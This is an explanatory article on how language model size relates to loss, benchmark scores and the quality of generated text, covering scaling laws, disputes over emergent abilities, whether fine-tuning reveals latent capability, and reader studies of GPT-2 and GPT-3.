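# How the quality of generated text grows with language model size, and whether fine-tuning reveals hidden capability

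## Model size, output quality and capability: the terms and the two questions

A large language model is a computer program that estimates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text. It writes by picking a continuation, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Between 2018 and 2020, the largest models grew from about 100 million adjustable numbers to 175 billion, and larger models predict text better. People disagree about how much better prediction improves the models' writing. They also disagree about whether a model that does badly in a field, and then does well after further training in it, has learned the field or had the ability all along.

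### Predicting the next token

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, put the usual vocabulary at 30,000 to 250,000 tokens; a common word is one token, while "preposterous" might split into three. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these, as Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, set out for the model GPT-2:

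p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(token n | all earlier tokens)

This example uses invented probabilities to compare a smaller and a larger model on the sentence "The kettle has boiled." The surprise at a token, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so each halving of the probability adds one bit.

| Token | Smaller model | Bits | Larger model | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
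| The | 1/8 | 3 | 1/8 | 3 |
| kettle | 1/1024 | 10 | 1/512 | 9 |
| has | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| boiled | 1/8 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| . | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Average (loss) | | 4.0 | | 3.4 |

Loss is the average surprise per token over a large body of real text, and lower is better. Some papers use natural logarithms and report nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Others report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. The smaller model here has a perplexity of 16, and the larger has about 10.6. A perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it faced 16 equally likely tokens.

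The larger model gains two bits on "boiled", which a reader might well call a better understanding of kettles. It gains another bit on "kettle", which nobody could guess well from "The" alone. Loss adds the two gains together without distinguishing between them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, acknowledges this limit of its method. The training objective weights every token equally, regardless of how much each one matters.

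### Size, data and training compute

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers. Training processes a large amount of text in batches and adjusts the parameters after each one, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. In this field, "size" nearly always means the number of parameters.

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, is different from model size. It depends on both the number of parameters and the number of tokens the model processes, so a small model with a long training run can use as much compute as a big one with a short run. For example, Brown and colleagues report that a GPT-3 variant with about 3 billion parameters and RoBERTa-Large, an older model with 355 million, each took roughly 50 petaflop/s-days (about 4 × 10²¹ operations) to train, although the GPT-3 variant was almost ten times as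 large.

GPT-3 came in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Because the data stayed the same, the family is unusually good for studying size. But compute rose with the number of parameters, so a curve through the eight models shows the effect of both together.

### What a base model does, and what later training changes

A base model is trained only to continue text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since web pages contain quizzes as well as replies. Users steer the model through the prompt, which doesn't change its parameters. Brown and colleagues call a prompt zero-shot if it contains only an instruction, one-shot if it adds one worked example, and few-shot if it adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. In an example from the blogger nostalgebraist (2020), the zero-shot prompt is a question about the capital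 of France. The few-shot prompt lists three countries with their capitals, then leaves the capital of Brazil blank.

Worked examples can raise a score for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples and 86.4% with several fill-in-the-blank examples. Brown and colleagues explain that without examples, nothing tells a language model that the next word should end the passage. The same format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20%, so a prompt can help a large model and hurt a small one, which changes the measured gap between them.

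A model produces probabilities, and some rule has to turn them into text. Chang and Bergen describe the common ones:

- greedy sampling always takes the most probable token;
- temperature sampling draws at random, with a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities;
- top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens;
- nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total.

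The same model can produce dull, repetitive prose under one decoding rule and nonsense under another. If the rule involves chance, a single good output may also be luck.

Fine-tuning changes the parameters by continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Brown and colleagues say this set usually contains thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. They may come from one field, such as medicine, or show a model following instructions in general. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For chat models, the score is often a prediction of which response people would prefer. Post-training covers all training after the base model, and practically every assistant the public uses has had a lot of it.

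### Three meanings of "quality"

People who say a model has improved may mean that it gives real text a higher probability, scores higher on a task, or writes text that readers like more. These measures can rate the same sentence differently.

Suppose a test document begins "The bridge at Elmford closed on Monday after", and the real article continues "a lorry struck the parapet." The model writes "engineers found cracks in two of its piers", but it had given the lorry continuation a probability of one in a thousand, which is very high for a whole phrase. The model therefore does very well on loss, which depends only on the probability it gave the real text. Its output scores zero on a benchmark that checks the cause of the closure against the article. A reader who has never heard of Elmford finds the output fluent and believable and might prefer it to the original, while someone who drove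 past the lorry would call it false.

The same thing happens in real evaluations. Radford and colleagues found that most of GPT-2's wrong answers on LAMBADA were valid continuations of the sentence but not valid last words. When they added a crude filter to screen out words unlikely to end a sentence, accuracy rose from 52.66% to 63.24% with no change to the model.

Post-training makes perplexity and human preference diverge more systematically. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) measured perplexity per word on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and academic papers. In the Llama 2 family, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters lowered perplexity from 9.9 to 8.8, while turning the 7-billion base model into a chat model raised it to 13.9. A second family, OLMo 2, showed the same pattern. Post-training therefore worsened the prediction of real text by roughly three to four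 times as much as the near-doubling of size improved it, even though developers do this training to produce responses that people prefer. Chat models are no longer trained to continue arbitrary web pages, so their higher perplexity need not mean that they write worse.

Post-training does seem to do some damage to the language itself, at least outside English. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) tests grammar in many languages, using pairs of sentences that differ in one small point. Across 42 models, accuracy rose with size, but post-trained models scored about 3.3 points lower than base models in a regression that controlled for size and model family.

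### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the two questions

The dispute began with two OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, which was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It came in four sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI released the sizes one at a time, starting with the smallest (124 million parameters) in February 2019 and holding back the largest for months. Radford and colleagues reported that the largest could answer questions about a document, and do some translation and summarising, without training on those tasks. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and was more than a hundred times larger.

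Enthusiasts saw this as a new kind of ability. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* calls the gains "qualitatively distinct" because GPT-2 had learned common language tasks, whereas GPT-3 had learned to follow directions and pick up new tasks from a few examples. Branwen thought the standard benchmarks had largely missed the change. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) likewise describes the ability to do tasks a model wasn't trained on, from few or no examples, as "mostly absent" in GPT-2. That description is slightly too strong for the no-example case, given what Radford and colleagues had found.

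nostalgebraist, who had used GPT-2 heavily and admired it, thought GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2". On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the score rose when the prompt went from no examples to one, and after that the line was close to flat, which is not what one would expect of a model that learns as it goes. A longer sceptical essay, by nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, holds that scaling mostly "de-noises" abilities already visible in small models.

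The sceptics and the enthusiasts were both comparing models that differed in more than size. GPT-3 was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, and GPT-2 on 40. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the record of a researchers' meeting, reports that participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from scaling both the model and its training data. Comparing the eight sizes of GPT-3 with each other isolates the effect of size better than comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3.

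This raised the question of whether a larger model writes better in proportion to its lower loss. Brown and colleagues considered a version of it, noting that the falling loss might reflect only "spurious details" of the training text, and replied that scores had risen across a broad range of tasks. Their reply is fair as far as scores go, but it leaves open what readers notice and whether equal drops in loss bring equal improvements in anything a reader cares about. Loss could fall smoothly for a long time through better guesses at names and punctuation, and then a small further drop could remove the blunder that showed a machine wrote the text.

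The other question is whether a model that improves with fine-tuning already had the ability. This question first arose about prompts, when Brown and colleagues could not tell whether worked examples taught GPT-3 a task or only helped it identify one it had learned in training. They suspected that the answer varied by task, because translation must be learned in training but unscrambling words might be learned from the prompt. nostalgebraist distinguished knowing how to do a task from "knowing we are doing it right now", and doubted that the arithmetic tests could tell these apart. Those prompts held 50 solved sums, and it is hard to say what the last one added to the other 49.

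The question is harder to answer for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning also changes the parameters. Training on a few thousand medical questions and answers might teach the model medical facts, or it might only teach it that a question calls for a short, correct answer. The score could rise by the same amount either way. The difference matters for judging what a model can do. If the model already had the ability, testing it by prompting alone understated that ability, and someone else could bring it out with a modest amount of further training.

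### Why a comparison of products is not a comparison of sizes

Comparing a current large model with a small one doesn't isolate the effect of size, because recent models also differ in their data and post-training, which can outweigh the parameter count. In *Zuse*, Imam (2026) gave several open models the same further training in choosing among fixed answers and tested them in 27 European languages. EuroLLM, with 22 billion parameters, scored 75.8%, while a Qwen model with 4 billion scored 77.8%. On an earlier training set, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model scored nine points below the small Qwen model. These were single training runs at a company, and the task was choosing answers rather than writing text. However, repeat runs of two small models changed their scores by at most half a point, so the nine-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

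Model size still matters. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected 92 open base models, from 11 million to 110 billion parameters, and tried to predict their scores on 12 benchmarks. Adding facts about architecture and data to the parameter and token counts improved the predictions by between 3% and 28%, depending on the benchmark. Where the improvement was smallest, parameter and token counts alone predicted scores nearly as well as all the recorded facts together. But these were base models, and post-training adds differences that outsiders can seldom see. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models interpret "if" sentences, found that no broad design feature reliably predicted which models would do better. It attributed the differences to largely opaque mixtures of training data, internal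 representations and fine-tuning.

Comparisons can therefore isolate the effect of size only within a family of models that share the same data and later training. For most commercial products, outsiders cannot check either condition and often do not know the parameter count.

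## What loss curves and benchmark curves say about quality

To measure the effect of size, some researchers train families of models with the same method, varying the number of parameters and the amount of text. They then fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the final losses. No other evidence about size rests on so many controlled comparisons. But the curve describes loss, and inferring the quality of generated text from loss takes several more steps, most of them disputed.

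### The scaling law and its constants

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models on web text, ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that store the vocabulary. When training text was plentiful, each doubling of model size cut the loss by about 5%. The network's shape, such as its ratio of depth to width, had little effect. On other kinds of text, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell along with the loss on web text. The team concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times larger and trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

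Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain what a writer will say next. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. On this evidence, model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. To test this conclusion, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300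 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement partly on Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are at each stage of training. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) points to other causes. The paper first reproduces Kaplan's result, in which the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.88. Counting the computation in the model's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70, correcting the warm-up at the start of training lowered it to 0.60, and tuning the optimizer lowered it to 0.52, all without decaying the learning rate. At an exponent of 0.5, model size and training data grow equally.

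Hoffmann's constants also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the law.

| Fit | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

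The original paper had printed b as 0.28, and that rounding alone made the fit poor. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The original constants imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is best, while the corrected ones give about 20, the ratio the team had used for Chinchilla. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that none of the three possible readings meaningfully changed the constants or the ratio of 20.

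### From 1 to 100 billion parameters

The table below uses the corrected constants to estimate how loss changes with model size. Losses are in nats, and the training text is held at 300 billion tokens, as for GPT-3.

| Parameters | Extra loss from finite size | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.357 | 2.306 | 10.0 |
| 10 billion | 0.160 | 2.110 | 8.2 |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | 2.021 | 7.5 |

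The first tenfold increase in model size lowers the loss by 0.197 nats, or 8.5%, and the second by 0.088 nats, or 4.2%. Hoffmann's original constants give almost the same falls (0.195 and 0.089), so the correction barely changes the estimated effect of size, though it considerably changes the loss floor and the value of more text. If the training text grows with the model, as is usual when scaling up, at 20 tokens per parameter, the falls are 0.399 and 0.176 nats. About half of that improvement therefore comes from the extra text.

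Under the formula, returns diminish as models grow. Each tenfold increase in parameters removes 55% of the remaining loss caused by finite model size, and at 100 billion parameters only 0.072 nats of that loss remain. Kaplan's simpler law has no floor on the loss, so every tenfold increase would cut the total loss by 16%.

The last row of the table is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, and extrapolations of this kind are shakier than the tidy formula suggests. One problem is the plus sign. Adding the terms implies that extra parameters are worth the same however much text the model trains on. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two sets of runs, 134 of their own and 404 from an earlier project, and found that size and text reinforce each other. They raised the sum of the two terms to a power k, which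 they fitted along with the other constants:

L(N, D) = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E

This cut the average error from 5.17% to 0.70% on three runs well beyond the fitted range. On the other set, the error for far extrapolations fell only from 2.46% to 2.31%. A 5% error on a loss near 2 is about 0.1 nats, which is more than the predicted gain from increasing model size from 10 to 100 billion parameters.

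The other problem is that quite different curves can fit the same results. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs and searched for curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of this variation comes from poor curve-fitting, because the standard fits were 2% to 180% worse than the best possible ones. But in an artificial example, the estimates from two curves within 1% of the best fit still differed 75-fold. We can be confident that loss falls with size and that each step brings less improvement, but much less confident about how much compute a particular future loss will require.

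### What a small average fall can contain

A reader may not notice a fall in loss of 0.088 nats per token. Over a passage of 100 tokens it adds up to 8.8 nats, and the effect depends on which tokens account for the fall.

If a larger model's improvement in loss is spread evenly over 100 tokens of real text, each token becomes about 9% more probable. A word that had a probability of 50% now has 55%, and the larger model's prose will look much the same as the smaller one's. The average loss would fall by the same amount if 98 of the tokens didn't change and the other two shared the whole improvement equally. Each of those two would become 83 times more probable, which could take it from 1% to 83%. They might be the name of the murderer in the last chapter and the word that shows whether the detective's partner is still alive. The smaller model would nearly always get them wrong, and the larger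 one would usually get them right.

Real improvements fall between these extremes, since training weights every token equally, whether or not it matters to a story's plot. nost argues that as a model grows, minimising loss directs its new capacity to whatever it predicts worst, so it becomes passable at everything before it excels at anything. On that view, each skill improves slowly, and a reader comparing models of neighbouring sizes sees almost no difference.

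### How errors compound

In a reply to nost's essay, janus, another writer who had experimented heavily with these models, explains how gradual improvement could still make them suddenly useful. If a task takes n tokens, any bad token ruins it, and each token is independently acceptable with probability p, then the chance of completing the task is p^n.

| Acceptable tokens | Success over 100 tokens | Success over 1,000 tokens | Expected bad tokens per 100 |
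|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | practically zero | 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.1 |

A model that gets 90% of tokens right is useless for a 100-token task, but one that gets 99% right succeeds more than a third of the time, which is useful if someone can check the results and discard the failures. janus adds that errors are especially damaging for a language model because it can't take a token back. A mistake becomes part of the text the model is continuing, and later tokens build on it, unless the prompt provides a way to correct it.

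nost pointed out in reply that ordinary prose also runs to hundreds of tokens, yet its quality improves smoothly with model size. One reason is that an odd word in a story rarely ruins it, because oddness comes in degrees and readers can overlook much of it. The other is that even small models choose an acceptable next word nearly every time in ordinary prose, so they start near the bottom of the table. Compounding makes a dramatic difference only when increasing model size moves a task through the middle of the range. nost suggested that arithmetic, one of the few skills that seemed to appear suddenly in GPT-3, might be such a task if the model has to get several internal steps right in a row to produce a single answer.

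The last column of the table, which counts blunders, is the better guide to the quality of prose. The count falls tenfold at each step, and the writing doesn't suddenly become good at any point. The success columns matter more for a computer program or a long sum, where one wrong symbol makes the whole result wrong.

The assumption of independence is the weak part of the calculation. Difficult tokens aren't spread evenly. If 98 tokens in a passage are certain to be right and the other two each have a 50% chance, the average reliability is still 99%, but the chance of a flawless passage is 25% rather than 37%. A model that rereads and repairs its work also breaks the assumption, but this raises the chance of a flawless passage.

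### Sudden abilities, or sudden scores?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities "emergent" if they are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. When they plotted task scores against scale, scores on some tasks stayed near chance through several model sizes and then rose sharply. Nobody could have predicted the rise from the smaller models alone. Abilities seemed to change abruptly even though the loss curves were smooth.

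Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is correct. If three models of increasing size get each token right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time, they will score 0.6%, 11% and 60%, because errors compound across the ten tokens. The ability seems to appear suddenly when measured by marks, although the share of correct tokens rises steadily. When the researchers re-plotted published results with continuous measures, most of the jumps became smooth curves. They allowed that some real discontinuities might exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

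Critics of emergence disputed the claim that jumps in all-or-nothing scores are unpredictable. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that they didn't say such scores are wrong. An invoice total with 95% of its digits right is useless to someone who needs the correct total, so for that person the jump is real. But anyone who had tracked the per-token figure could have seen the improvement coming.

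Du and colleagues tested whether continuous scoring always has this effect, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They took copies of models saved at intermediate points in training and gave them two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. They scored each copy in three ways:

- the share of questions it got right;
- the probability it gave to the right option;
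- the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth. With four options, an even spread scores 0.75 and a certain, correct answer scores 0.

All three measures began to improve only when the training loss fell below a certain level. Two of the three are continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the threshold. Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size. Under their definition, an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

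This is good evidence that continuous scores don't remove every threshold, but weaker evidence that models gain knowledge suddenly. A multiple-choice exam also requires a model to match the right answer to its letter. A model that can't do this will score at chance however much history or chemistry it has learned, so the threshold might be where models learn the format.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other discontinuities that remain when researchers change the metric. Some appear when researchers repeat the same training from different random starting points. The runs split into those with the skill and those without it, but averaging many of them produces a gradual curve that matches no single run. The shape of a curve therefore doesn't prove whether learning was gradual or sudden.

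### The presidents test

A small experiment by nost shows how much the choice of score can matter when testing a single piece of knowledge. Researchers at OpenAI had asked models of different sizes to name the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest gave the right answers almost no probability. Larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest got both right. According to the chart's caption, models with 100 million parameters think every president is George Washington, and models with 3 billion understand the order.

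nost had seen much smaller models get more obscure facts right and suspected the question format. So nost gave the models a plain list of presidents with their dates of office, from Washington to Trump, and read off the prediction for the first token of each new name. The useful figure was the rank of the right answer: whether it was the model's first choice, its second, and so on down the vocabulary. Judged by first guesses or by raw probabilities, the small GPT-2 models looked ignorant. Judged by rank, they often had the right answer among their top ten.

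That is far above chance in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but it doesn't amount to having learned the order. A model that had learned only who had been president, and ranked the 45 or so entries at random, would still put the right one in its top ten more than a fifth of the time. Several presidents also share a first name, so a prediction of "John" could be counted as correct even if the model had the wrong John. And nost warned that the results probably depend on the wording of the prompt. The experiment does show that a model can have partial knowledge even when its first guess is wrong, and that the OpenAI chart made the difference between sizes look more abrupt than it was. Whether such partial knowledge should count as a hidden capability is a harder question, because someone who relies on the model's first answer gets no benefit when the right answer is ranked seventh.

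### Predicting task scores from loss

Developers could forecast task scores from a scaling law if loss predicted those scores reliably. For Chinchilla and Gopher, loss correctly predicted which model would score higher but gave little indication of the margin. The law's corrected constants put Chinchilla's loss about 0.03 nats below Gopher's, and the original constants put it about 0.05 below. Both differences are under 3%. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher.

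The loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found make prediction even harder. If a developer's small models all have losses above the threshold, they will all score at chance, and extrapolating from those scores gives chance scores for larger models too. One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the small models first, in the hope that scores then start to rise at a smaller model size.

Even above a threshold, loss averages over all of the test text, while a benchmark depends on only a small part of what that text covers. Two models can therefore have the same average loss but different strengths, for example if one trained on more computer code and the other on more fiction. This fits with Liu and colleagues' finding that parameter and token counts alone don't fully predict benchmark scores.

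### Scoring the prose automatically

Most benchmarks score whether answers are correct, not how well they are written. *LegalEval-Q* (Li and Wu, 2025) tried to score the writing itself, using a system trained on answers to Chinese legal questions, with ratings that an AI system drafted and experts reviewed. In this system, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters critiques each answer's relevance, accuracy, structure and language, and a second component turns the answer and critique into a score. Li and Wu then ran 49 models on 60 new questions. The Qwen2.5 family, which comes in seven sizes, gives the clearest evidence on the effect of size.

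| Parameters (billions) | Mean text score | Standard deviation across questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.3 | 12.4 |
| 1.5 | 68.1 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 76.8 | 7.4 |
| 7 | 79.6 | 7.6 |
| 14 | 80.1 | 7.0 |
| 32 | 80.2 | 8.1 |
| 72 | 82.3 | 6.7 |

The text score rises by 24 points from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and by 2.7 points from 7 to 72 billion. Li and Wu say that text quality levels off at 14 billion parameters and mathematical reasoning at 7 billion, but in their own figures nearly all of the gain in text quality also comes by 7 billion. The size term in the corrected scaling law falls by 0.27 nats over the first range and by 0.10 over the second. The comparison is rough because the law's constants come from other models and other text, but the text score flattens much more sharply than loss would.

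The plateau could come from the writing or from the scorer. The scorer can't award more than 96, but that limit doesn't explain a plateau at 80, because other models scored above 90. Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model with about a fortieth of the parameters of the largest Qwen2.5, scored 92.7. In this test, a newer training recipe raised scores far more than size did.

ChatGPT-4o's result also raises doubts about what the score means. It got 74.6, below the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. It may write worse answers about Chinese law, or the scorer may have learned to reward the style of two DeepSeek models, which wrote the highest-rated answers in its training data. The score also combines the quality of the prose with the soundness of the law, since the critiques cover both. And a scorer built on a 7-billion-parameter model may be unable to tell a good answer from a better one.

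*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) bases its main comparison on how surprising a text is, rather than on quality ratings. Sui gave 28 models the openings of professionally written short stories from *The New Yorker* or a collection written in workshops. Each model wrote a continuation as long as the author's next sentence, then computed the average surprise per token of both. The human sentences were two to four times as surprising as the models' own.

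Among base models, size barely affected the ratio, which changed by at most 0.13 between the smallest and largest models in a family. On the *New Yorker* stories, for example, the OLMo 2 base models had a ratio of 2.18 at 7 billion parameters and 2.15 at 32 billion. Size mattered more after post-training, which raised the ratio by 38% in the 7-billion-parameter model but by only 8% in the 32-billion-parameter one.

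The ratio has a serious flaw, which Sui investigated. A model is bound to assign high probability to text it generated itself. When a separate model scored the continuations of four post-trained models, the human sentences were only 1.02 to 1.16 times as surprising as those continuations. Most of the gap first reported therefore came from using each model to score its own text.

Sui puts more weight on a second measure, pointwise mutual information, which compares the probability of a sentence given the story so far with its probability without that context. A high value means that the sentence follows closely from what came before, and the models' sentences had higher values than the human authors' did. With the independent scorer, the models' values were still higher, but the gap on the *New Yorker* stories shrank to between a fifth and a third of its former size.

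On this second measure, size does seem to help a little. In each of the three families with base models of several sizes, the largest was 6% to 14% closer to the human authors than the smallest. But the independent scorer never assessed the base models, so these figures still come from models scoring themselves.

Surprise is also a poor measure of quality. Words drawn at random from a dictionary would be more surprising than good prose. Sui compared surprise with the ratings of an automatic judge trained on experts' preferences and found average correlations of only about 0.07 to 0.11. In about a third of the comparisons, the ratings peaked at a high level of surprise and then declined.

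## What readers notice when the model gets bigger

Automatic scorers miss some aspects of text quality, so readers eventually need to test any claim about how model size affects prose. Most of the detailed evidence from readers dates from 2020 to 2023 and concerns GPT-2 and GPT-3. Those models are now outdated, but researchers were able to compare several sizes of them under the same conditions.

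### How many samples it takes to find a good one

Gwern Branwen, who generated a great deal of poetry with GPT-2 and GPT-3, measured quality by counting how many samples it took to find one worth showing to others. In the counts nost quotes, the smallest GPT-2 took a few hundred samples, the largest took 50 to 100, and GPT-3 took only three to five once Branwen had found a good prompt.

The success rate rose at least tenfold, from 1–2% to 20–33%, but the text itself may have changed less than that. If a poem has 100 tokens and a single bad one spoils it, cutting the bad tokens from about 4 per hundred to 1.4, on average, is enough to raise the success rate from 1.5% to 25%.

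The counts come from one enthusiast, Branwen, who knew which model had written each poem and decided what was good enough. Branwen had fine-tuned GPT-2 on poetry but only prompted GPT-3, so the comparison may understate the difference between the base models. On the other hand, GPT-3 benefited from the time Branwen spent on its prompts.

nost's objection was that a success rate hides what the failures are like. Half marks in a maths exam can mean that a student knows half the methods, or knows them all and got tired. Teachers assume something of this kind, which is why they can infer from a mark what a student understands. A language model may instead fail at random, or fail when a question reads "solve for x" and succeed when it reads "find x". It may even repeat an early slip all the way down the page, because a student who made that slip once would probably make it again, and the model's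 task is to continue the text plausibly. nost thought that larger models made fewer mistakes, but that the remaining ones were no easier to make sense of.

### A bot at four sizes

nost (the blogger nostalgebraist under a shorter name) had an unusual amount of experience to go on. nost ran a bot that wrote posts on the blogging site Tumblr, more than 80,000 of them by 2021, and for a long time read every one. The bot began on a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. It then moved to 1.5 billion, and later to models of 2.7 and 6.1 billion parameters from EleutherAI, a group that releases open models.

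Each increase in model size made an "almost imperceptible" difference, which nost was willing to attribute to confirmation bias. Together, the increases made the bot feel a little smarter at 6.1 billion parameters than at 774 million, but nost couldn't name one thing it had learned along the way. The only visible new behavior was an occasional post in a language other than English, which started at 2.7 billion parameters and probably came from a change in the training text. The bot improved by writing more text, on average, before it stopped making sense.

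This is good evidence about small increases in model size, but weaker evidence about large ones. The bot's largest model was only eight times the size of its smallest, while GPT-3 is more than a hundred times the size of the largest GPT-2. nost also saw no sudden change when using GPT-3 directly, but had used it for much less time.

Heavy readers and casual ones may also disagree because they have seen different amounts of text. Suppose a model makes an absurd mistake once in 200 samples. Someone who reads 20 samples has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and will assume the model gets such things right. Someone who reads 2,000 will see it about ten times. nost compares this to noticing cracks in a floor until there no longer seems to be a floor.

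First impressions also distort the comparison. nost planned but never wrote a section arguing that people attribute their astonishment to the size of whichever model they tried first. Those who started with GPT-3 were impressed by many things that GPT-2 could already do.

### Do larger models fail just as badly?

From this reading, nost concluded that a larger model writes for longer before it fails, but that the failure is just as absurd. The main example is a GPT-3 sample that begins as a nearly word-for-word copy of the Wikipedia article on the sixth Harry Potter film. The facts are right until the plot summary, where the headmaster Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in the hospital wing. The text then turns into a cheerful amateur review of the film, followed by the stray word "Advertisements". According to nost, no human would write this, even as a joke.

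nost admits to having searched through plenty of unobjectionable text to find that sample. It shows that GPT-3 could fail this badly, but a hand-picked example can't show that its typical failure was as bad as GPT-2's. nost also published the essay as an unfinished draft, in November 2021, with a warning that some of its claims no longer had the author's full endorsement. The thesis about failures carries no specific retraction.

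janus, whose reply was largely admiring, agreed that GPT-3's skills were scattered and inconsistent, but thought that many of its mistakes were not failures of ability. Sometimes the prompt was ambiguous, or the model was continuing the text as a careless writer would. janus expected such mistakes to become easier to prevent as models grew, and pointed to OpenAI's instruction-trained models, which reliably carried out one-line requests that sent the base models off in random directions. That example is really about training, since the instruction-trained models had been through more of it.

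janus's other point bears more directly on size. People learn early that objects continue to exist when out of sight, and learn to imitate a famous author's style much later, if ever. Language models do it the other way round. Someone who knew only GPT-2 could easily have concluded that keeping track of objects would always defeat such models, however well they wrote. GPT-3 had little trouble with it. If janus is right, a whole class of mistakes largely disappeared between the two models, and the remaining failures were of a different kind.

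nost answered that a model can memorise far more than it understands. On this account, a large network stores huge numbers of texts in compressed form and blends the ones that resemble the prompt. The superficial details mostly cancel out and the deeper patterns reinforce one another, so the output can look like reasoning well beyond the point where the model can reason. nost offered this as speculation. It would explain why good text and senseless text can come from the same model a few lines apart.

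### Can readers tell who wrote the article?

The team that built GPT-3 tested all eight sizes of the model on readers. They took 25 short articles from a news site and had each model write articles of about 200 words from the headlines and subtitles. Across the experiments, 621 readers in the United States judged whether a person or a machine had written each article. Half the articles in every quiz were written by people, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, some readers saw articles from a deliberately bad model and judged 86% correctly.

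| Parameters | Correct judgements | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 76% | 72–80% |
| 350 million | 61% | 58–65% |
| 760 million | 68% | 64–72% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% |
| 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% |
| 175 billion | 52% | 49–54% |

All eight models had the same training text, and size clearly matters, but the progress is uneven. Between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, a nineteenfold increase, accuracy hardly changed apart from a rise at 760 million. Over roughly the range that nost's bot covered, accuracy fell from 68% to 60%, which fits nost's report of a small but perceptible improvement.

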